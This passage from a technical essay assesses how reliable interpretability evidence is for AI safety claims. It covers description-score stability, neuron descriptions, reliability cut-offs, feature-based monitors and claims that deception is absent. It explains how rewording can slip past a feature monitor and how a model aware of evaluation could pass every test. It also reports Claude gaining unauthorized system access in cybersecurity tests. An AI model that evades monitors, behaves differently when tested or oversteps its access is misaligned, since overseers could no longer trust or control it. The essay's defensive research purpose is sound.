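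Random draws should not shift hundreds of features together, let alone in the same pattern in two unrelated models. One possible cause is a shared random seed. If the program picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages, the mix of strong and weak activations would vary between draws but be much the same for all features within a draw. A team could remove a seed effect by using a different seed for each feature, but it could reduce real sampling error only by using more data.

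The simulation scores may also be noisy because each one is based on so little data. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for every token, but their prompt asks the scorer for one number per passage. When the true correlation is low, a correlation computed from ten passages has a standard error of roughly 0.3, which is about as large as the spread between features.

### How many draws a reliable score would take

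Mean detection scores on Pythia varied only from 0.61 to 0.63 between draws, so their coefficient of 0.178 can be used to project how many draws a given reliability would require. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.75 would require 0.75 × 0.822 / (0.178 × 0.25), or about 14 independent draws, and 0.90 would require about 42. The 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.126 to 0.232, so reaching 0.75 could require from 10 to 21 draws. On Apertus, where the coefficient is 0.071, reaching 0.75 would require about 40.

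These draws all come from the same 100 passages, so the projection covers only new draws from that pool. Fourteen draws of ten passages would have to reuse some of them. The text collection remains a hidden facet, and its coefficients are just as low.

Each draw produces its own description, so the mean of the 14 scores measures how well the pipeline can describe the feature, not how good any one description is. A team that wants to rely on one particular description should keep it fixed and score it on many new passages.

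### Comparing the experiments

The intraclass correlations of 0.82 for rewording and 0.18 for redrawing exaggerate how differently the two affect detection scores, because an intraclass correlation also depends on how much scores vary between features. The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the error variance in each experiment on Pythia.

| Choice varied | Variance of detection scores | Intraclass correlation | Implied error variance |
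|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.0120 | 0.82 | 0.0021 |
| Explainer | 0.0028 | 0.75 | 0.0007 |
| Draw of examples | 0.0031 | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

Redrawing the examples added only slightly more error than rewording the description. The coefficients differ mainly because scores varied four times as much in the rewording experiment, perhaps because the scoring passages differed, so comparing the coefficients overstates the effect of redrawing. The explainer experiment is a fairer comparison because its total variance is similar. Redrawing added nearly four times as much error as changing the explainer, and about five times as much on Apertus, so it is still a serious source of error for detection scores.

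Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated variance components for the pipeline choices and the autoencoder's design. Redrawing accounts for 47% to 63% of the total for simulation and purity, and the text collection accounts for 46% to 60% for detection. The autoencoder's design accounts for at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it reaches 15%. These percentages sum to about 100 without including the variance between features, so they show how the remaining variance is divided and cannot serve as reliability coefficients. Some also differ from those in the main text. For example, redrawing accounts for 50% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores in the detailed results but 59% in the main text.

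The components are approximate because the design is only partly crossed. Van der Ben and colleagues fitted a single model to partly overlapping sets of features, so they could not detect interactions such as an explainer that does badly only on source code. Differences between the experiments, such as the fourfold difference in variance in the table, can also contribute to the components. The factors also have few levels, with only two explainers.

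### A check before using the scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that researchers can run before comparing scores. They repeat the evaluation several times, changing one pipeline choice, and calculate the intraclass correlation and the lift (the overlap between the highest-scoring features relative to chance). Van der Ben and colleagues recommend redrawing the examples by default because this takes few resources and often causes the most instability. Scores fail the check if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2.

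The lift requirement is lenient because, with 250 features, two top-ten lists reach a lift of 2 when they share an average of about 0.8 features. On Pythia, detection scores passed this part of the check under redrawing with a lift of 2.09, though two draws typically shared fewer than one of their ten best features. After rewording, the lists shared about nine. Researchers can also improve the check by calculating the coefficient with and without the shifts between rounds, as Liljequist and colleagues advise. A large gap between the two values would have revealed the problem with the simulation scores.

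Comparing the descriptions themselves is not an adequate substitute, because similar descriptions can receive very different simulation scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to the description "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" or a close variant. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

A high similarity score also does not prove that descriptions agree. Descriptions from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on Pythia. But the descriptions of one Apertus feature from four text collections still had a similarity of 0.81, even though they ranged from titles and headings to passive constructions and assembly code. Without a baseline from unrelated features, 0.89 is only weak evidence that the descriptions are stable.

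### Scores that need no description

A description score can also be reliable without measuring the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software that built the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature was active and 3.6 where it was not. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the language models that read the descriptions. A rule that was not given that number still scored 0.90 on 500 other features.

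Such a rule would give the same score to any description, however wrong. Chen points out that van der Ben and colleagues' design cannot reveal a cue of this kind, because a cue present in every condition adds no variance.

The stored scorers did not appear to follow the number of marks, so this does not prove that their scores came from the cue. Descriptions also carry information. When Chen cut passages at random positions to remove cues about where the activation peaks, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations, compared with 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. The results cast doubt on how high published scores are, but they don't show that rankings of features are wrong. A team can check its own scores by also scoring shuffled descriptions and a rule that ignores the description.

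The problem also affects neurons. In the scoring data that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL, each neuron's five most activating passages come first. For 400 neurons, a rule predicting activations from this order alone had an average correlation of 0.23 with the real activations, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so its advantage may be somewhat inflated.

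### Descriptions of individual neurons

In an early test of neuron descriptions, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) found that high scores could be misleading. They took 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of neurons reached. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit it, and they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron.

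Huang and colleagues found that the neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and that the descriptions covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". They counted any activation above zero, which is strict because a neuron may be weakly active on many words that hardly matter. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored zero, so the descriptions were far better than chance.

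The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of passages contain "2001", the five random passages have only about a 5% chance of revealing the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affect the model's answers. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. Changing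 a single neuron did not alter the answer in any task, although other neurons could have compensated.

GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL are now old models, and newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a description into separate conditions that each activate the neuron. This suits neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because a single description of such a neuron might change with the examples sampled.

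*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that describes a neuron using its weights instead of its activations. ROTATE searches for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that strongly favour a small number of words, describes each direction, and combines the descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as those from activation-based methods.

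The search for directions uses no text, so redrawing passages cannot affect it. Avrahamy and colleagues also found the same directions from different random starting points. But the language model that describes each direction is also given the passages that activate it most, so the choice of passages can still affect the wording of the description. A coefficient for redrawn passages would measure the size of this effect.

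Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the effect of the chosen data mathematically, mainly with vision models in mind. In their setting, the description is whichever concept from a fixed list best matches the neuron's activations on n inputs. If the match is measured by accuracy and the list has C concepts, then with probability 1 − δ every estimate is within

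√(log(2C/δ) / (2n))

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.023, so the chosen concept is at most 0.046 worse than the best one. For AUROC, the denominator is also multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. If that share is 0.1%, the margin grows to 0.73, which guarantees nothing. Accuracy avoids this problem but is a poor measure for rare concepts, because almost any rare concept matches a mostly inactive neuron on most inputs.

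Even when the margin is small, a new sample could lead to a different description, because two concepts may match the neuron almost equally well. Yan and colleagues therefore repeat the search on bootstrap resamples and report a set of concepts, built to include the true one with a chosen probability. If the set for neuron 812 contained both "weapons" and "break-ins", an auditor could not determine from the data which description is right.

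## How much reliability safety claims need

After measuring the stability of a neuron-level finding, researchers must still decide what value is good enough. Three studies from 2026 propose minimum values on different scales, and psychological testing has an older rule of thumb. Only the testing rule accounts for the stakes of a decision, and only roughly. The harm a mistake would cause is a better guide, and it differs greatly between a researcher looking for ideas to investigate and a company claiming that a model is safe.

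### The proposed cut-offs on one scale

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise Jaccard index J is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Cavus and colleagues flag a set of neurons if J falls below 0.7 over at least five resamples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5 as the pass mark and counts 0.75 as good. Psychologists commonly ask for 0.90 or more when a test score will be used to make an important decision about an individual. For small sets of equal size drawn from a large pool, the formula D = 2J/(1 + J) puts J on the same scale as the other values.

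| Cut-off | Jaccard index | Chance-corrected overlap | Neurons out of 50 not named again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC of 0.5, pass mark for description scores | 0.33 | 0.50 | 25 |
| ICC of 0.75, "good" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 12 or 13 |
| J of 0.7, hallucination neurons | 0.70 | 0.82 | 9 |
| J of 0.8, circuits | 0.80 | 0.89 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.90, tests of individuals | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5 |

The proposal for circuits and the rule for testing individuals are nearly the same. At a J of 0.8, a second run would miss about 11% of the neurons that the first run named. The share of each list that is wrong can be smaller, because both runs make errors. Suppose that 50 neurons truly belong to the set, and that each run finds a share f of them and fills the remaining places with neurons that no other run names. Two runs then share f² of their members, so an overlap of 0.89 implies that f is 0.94 and about 6% of each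 list is wrong.

Whether published results count as reliable depends on the cut-off. The hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected with BioASQ had a J of 0.69, just below the cut-off of 0.7. The same figure converts to 0.82, which is "good" on the ICC scale. In the bootstrap experiments by Méloux and colleagues, none of the seven non-trivial combinations of task and model reaches a J of 0.7, yet three convert to at least 0.75.

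The cut-offs have little justification. Méloux and colleagues call theirs tentative and say that principled thresholds need wider discussion. Cavus and colleagues explain that a low J indicates sensitivity to the data's composition, which supports preferring high values but does not explain why the limit should be 0.7. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* takes its ICC bands from a guideline by Koo and Li in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, and adds that lower values can be acceptable in some applications. Its cut-offs are for researchers who compare scores between papers, and it describes meeting them as a minimum condition that does not guarantee validity.

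The ICC bands also describe the reliability of scores, so a "good" ICC doesn't guarantee that the named set of neurons is stable. If scores are normally distributed and each run names the top 50 of 350,000 neurons, two runs whose scores correlate at 0.75 share only about 7 named neurons. The correlation would have to be about 0.997 for J to reach 0.8.

The number of resamples matters too. With only five resamples and eight selected neurons, the difference between 0.69 and 0.70 is meaningless. Even with many more resamples, a circuit could pass the test at 0.8 and still change completely with a new wording or scoring method.

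Cavus and colleagues also set limits for other checks. They flag a finding if more than about 30% of the selected neurons correlate above 0.7 with an unselected neuron, or if fewer than half rank at the top of a dense probe. Their hallucination neurons failed both checks on all three datasets. They are much more lenient about a change of dataset, raising a concern only when mean J is at or near zero. The three pairs of datasets for Gemma had a mean J of 0.12, which would arguably pass. That limit is too lenient for a claim that certain neurons drive hallucination in general, because such a claim should hold across datasets.

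A fixed cut-off also gives researchers a reason to optimize for it. Méloux and colleagues propose search methods that penalize edges whose scores vary between inputs. These methods could be useful, but researchers who select for stability have to show separately that the selected units have the claimed effect.

### Requirements by use

The table derives requirements from four uses of a neuron-level finding. The last column contains reasoned proposals, not established standards.

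| Use | Facets to treat as random | Ranking or level | Cost of an error | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study next | Input samples | Ranking | Wasted follow-up work or a missed lead | Chance-corrected overlap of about 0.3 |
| Editing or freezing named neurons | Input samples, wordings, probe seeds | Ranking, or level if the rule uses an effect size | The behaviour survives, or the edit damages something else | Selection in most of at least five fresh runs, and a tested effect |
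| Running a monitor on them | Wordings, topics, kinds of user | Level | Missed harm or false alarms | Dependability of at least 0.90 for each conversation, and a miss rate measured under deliberate rewording |
| Assuring others that a dangerous property is absent | All of the above, plus methods, autoencoder seeds and test settings | Level | People rely on a dangerous model | A measured detection rate, with a lower confidence limit of about 95% |

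A team choosing what to study next can tolerate many errors because follow-up work will expose them. If another run would name a fraction D of the listed neurons again, the team needs an average of 1/D follow-up tests to find each repeatable lead. That is two tests at an overlap of 0.5 and about three at 0.3. A neuron picked at random from 350,000 has a 1 in 7,000 chance of being among another run's 50, so even a list with an overlap of 0.3 does about 2,100 times better than guessing.

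When a team is choosing which neurons to investigate, missing one that matters is worse than including one that doesn't, because nobody will examine the missed neuron. The team can reduce this risk by combining the lists from several runs. If each run has a 50% chance of selecting a certain neuron, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is about 3%. The team can use the same scoring method for every run, as long as it doesn't later claim that any method would find these neurons.

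**Editing or freezing named neurons.** The reliability required depends on whether the intervention needs the complete set. At a J of 0.8, each run in the earlier example finds 94% of the 50 true neurons. If a run finds or misses each neuron independently, it has about a 5% chance of finding all 50. When a mechanism fails unless every neuron is present, missing a few hardly matters for disabling it but matters a great deal for protecting it by freezing its neurons.

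If the team runs the method five times and keeps the neurons that at least three runs select, the chance of finding all 50 rises from 5% to about 92%, and most of the neurons that only one run selected drop out. With an overlap of 0.5 instead of 0.89, the same rule would miss about 15% of the true neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single one, and selection frequencies from repeated runs are a simple version of this.

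The runs must differ in everything the claim treats as random. If all five runs use the same wording, they will probably all miss a neuron that matters only under other wordings. A team that edits the top fifty neurons needs only the ranking to be right, but a team that applies a rule based on effect size also needs the sizes themselves to be accurate.

The set of neurons doesn't have to be perfect for most edits, because the team can measure the result and restore the old weights if the edit fails. Freezing is harder to check because it is meant to protect a behaviour during later training, so a good result on today's prompts is weak evidence. The team would have to run some typical later training and see whether the behaviour survives.

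**Running a monitor.** A deployed monitor uses a fixed set of neurons, so a second search doesn't need to find the same ones. Reliability now depends on whether a conversation would get the same score if the user had phrased the same request differently. The score's absolute level matters because the monitor raises an alarm at a fixed threshold.

Suppose the observed scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a dependability of Φ, and the errors are normally distributed. The errors then have a standard deviation of √(1 − Φ). The table shows how often the monitor would miss a harmful conversation whose average score over all acceptable wordings is 0.5 above the threshold.

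| Dependability | Chance of a miss with one wording | Chance that at least one of 20 wordings gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24% | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 6% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 23% |

For ordinary users, this supports something like the psychologists' 0.90, since the monitor makes a decision about each conversation separately. The coefficient is not enough when users try to evade the monitor, because someone who can test 20 wordings needs only one to succeed. A team should therefore measure misses on wordings chosen to defeat the monitor. The last column assumes independent errors, so the exact figures will differ.

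Score shifts that affect all conversations also matter. If a threshold gives false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations and a new domain raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to about 3.4%. This could overwhelm reviewers, because when one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, even a monitor with 94% detection and 1% false alarms produces more than 100 false alarms for each true one. The thresholds of the hallucination probes described earlier also transferred less well between datasets than their rankings did.

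### Stable effects from unstable sets

One objection is that the exact set of neurons doesn't matter. If many different sets work equally well, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for circuits, a team needs a stable effect and can ignore which set produced it.

For editing and monitoring, the objection is largely right. A team can test it by running the whole search several times, applying the same intervention with each selected set, and measuring the effects on new prompts. Suppose that five runs produce sets with little overlap, and that ablating them lowers refusal by 23, 24, 25, 26 and 27 percentage points. The mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 1.6. If effects are normally distributed, there is a 95% chance that a sixth set would lower refusal by at least

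25 − 2.13 × 1.58 × √(1 + 1/5) = 21.3 points

where 2.13 is the relevant value of the t distribution for five runs. If random sets matched by layer lower refusal by only 2 points, the team has good evidence that its procedure works, although it can't say which neurons are responsible.

A reliability coefficient would be misleading here. It measures how distinguishable the sets are, so it would be close to zero if all sets worked equally well, which is the result the team wants. The mean effect and its spread are more useful. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the coefficient of variation of the circuit error (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

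Reports must include the mean because an effect can be stable but poor. Across the bootstrap circuits of Méloux and colleagues, the coefficient of variation was 0.12 for circuit error and 0.34 for J, so performance varied less than membership. But the mean error was 0.44, so these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on nearly half of the inputs.

A stable effect also doesn't show by itself that an edit has removed a mechanism. Suppose that three groups of neurons can each produce refusal without the others. Ablating any one group would leave refusal unchanged, so the measured effect would be stable at zero. A team that concluded that none of the groups mattered would be wrong. Freezing one group would also fail to protect refusal if later training changed how the other two affect the answer.

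Some claims are about which neurons belong in a set. If a developer gives an auditor a list of 50 neurons to watch in future versions of a model, the auditor needs to know that these 50 are not an arbitrary choice among thousands. A stable effect supports the procedure for making the list but doesn't justify choosing these particular neurons.

An intermediate option is to name only the neurons that form a stable core. Méloux and colleagues point out that their index counts all edges equally, so it could be low even when a stable core produces most of the effect. Suppose that 5 of 50 neurons produce 80% of the total effect and appear in every run, while half of the other 45 recur from one run to the next. The ordinary overlap is (5 + 22.5)/50, or 0.55. Weighted by effect, it is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.90. The finding would then justify naming the five neurons but not the other 45. These weights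 are meaningful only if the neurons' separate effects roughly add up to the total, which the team can check by ablating the core alone.

### Claims that a property is absent

A claim that a model has no deception circuit or hidden goal rests on a search that found nothing. Repeating the search shows whether it would find nothing again, but not whether it would detect such a circuit or goal if the model had one.

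Let π be the probability that the property is present before the search, and s the detection rate, which is the chance that the search finds it when it is present. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that the property is present after a negative result is

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If the prior probability π is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 5.3% when the detection rate is 50%, and to 0.55% when the rate is 95%. If the detection rate is zero, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many times the team repeats the search.

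Repeating a search can even be useless when the method is perfectly reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the property is present. If five searches each have an independent 50% chance of finding it when it is present, five negative results lower the probability to 0.35%. But if the method always detects half of all such properties and never detects the other half, the first negative result lowers the probability to 5.3% and the next four don't change it. The five negative results would look equally consistent in both cases.

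The formula also gives the detection rate that a decision needs. If people are willing to accept a remaining probability t, then the miss rate can be at most

1 − s = t(1 − π) / (π(1 − t))

If the starting probability is 10% and the tolerated probability is 0.5%, the search has to detect the property about 95% of the time. Tolerating only 0.1% raises the requirement to about 99%. If the starting probability is 1%, a detection rate of 50% is enough to reach 0.5%. The proposed limit of 95% therefore suits a moderately plausible danger and a moderately strict standard, and the requirement should rise with the harm a mistake could do.

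To measure a detection rate, one team can give some models the property and have another team search for it without knowing which models have it. If the search succeeds in all n cases, the 95% lower confidence limit on the detection rate is 0.05^(1/n). Reaching a limit of 90% takes 29 successes in a row, 95% takes 59, and 99% takes 299. With one failure, reaching 95% would take 93 cases. The test should also include models without the property, because a search that flags every model would have a detection rate of 100% and be worthless.

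These numbers apply to real dangers only if the planted cases resemble them. A goal that researchers quickly train into a model might leave a more concentrated trace than one that develops gradually during training. If the planted cases are easier to find, the measured rate will be too high, and planting more of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found no image-refusal neurons in a model that plainly refused harmful images, so failing to find deception neurons would be weak evidence about whether a model deceives. Autoencoders can miss features too. If a model's representation of deception corresponded to a feature that recurs in at most 5% of retrained autoencoders, an auditor who trained five new ones would have at most a 23% chance of finding it again.

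Searches of transcripts, which don't examine a model's internals, can miss their target in the same way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported three incidents on July 30, 2026. The AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts had missed some in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, and they contained a fourth incident. The first scan therefore found three of the four known incidents. This 75% is an optimistic estimate of its detection rate, because the total excludes any undiscovered incidents.

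### Internal evidence in developers' reports

Developers already use evidence from inside their models in safety assessments. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one example. (A system card is a developer's report on a model and its tests.) Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It used a snapshot from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify causally important features, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

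The autoencoder's seed, the attribution method and the passages used for labelling could each change this result. The most relevant checks on a claim that a feature influenced one recorded response are repeating the analysis with other attribution methods and suppressing the feature to test its effect directly.

*Section 4b*, another page of the same notes, describes how Anthropic used features as a monitor. An automated pipeline identified features for concepts including deception, distress, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. If developers use such a monitor only to follow the average rate of deception, errors on individual transcripts matter less because many cancel out, but errors in choosing the features remain, because the monitor uses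 the same features to score every transcript.

The model also changes as training continues. If researchers use one autoencoder for several snapshots, a drop in a deception feature's activity could mean that the model deceives less or that the feature no longer fits the model's activations. Researchers could distinguish the two by retraining the autoencoder on a later snapshot and scoring a fixed set of transcripts with both versions.

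Newer tools describe a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to reconstruct the activation from that text. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but it doesn't by itself show that a human reader would draw the right conclusion, because the two models train together and could come to use words in unusual ways. Before using such a description to support a safety claim, a team should check whether its main point recurs in repeated descriptions and with separately trained pairs of models.

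Risk reports make broader claims about absence. A heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". In the *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic expresses its conclusion as a probability, arguing that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training processes for the models in question, and the alignment assessment.

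Stating a probability is an improvement because readers can then ask what detection rate would justify it. The four claims strengthen each other only to the extent that their errors are independent. If earlier models also had a kind of misalignment that the assessments could not detect, experience with those models and a new assessment would both give false reassurance for the same reason.

Anthropic lists among the limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. In generalizability theory, the test setting would then be a hidden facet. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would pass any number of tests with new prompts and seeds, and its consistent results would not show how it behaves elsewhere. Internal evidence could help if researchers can detect this recognition, but they would need to know how often their method detects it when it is present,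 just as they would when searching for deception.

Outside reviewers can assess such claims only with suitable evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work from a report alone cannot resample the prompts, retrain an autoencoder or plant a test case, so they depend on whatever repeat runs and detection rates the developer reports.

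Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardized claims that others could clearly verify or falsify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A checkable claim that a search of a model's internals did not find some property would state what the property was, how many planted cases the team used and how it made them, how many of those the search found, and how often it flagged models without the property.
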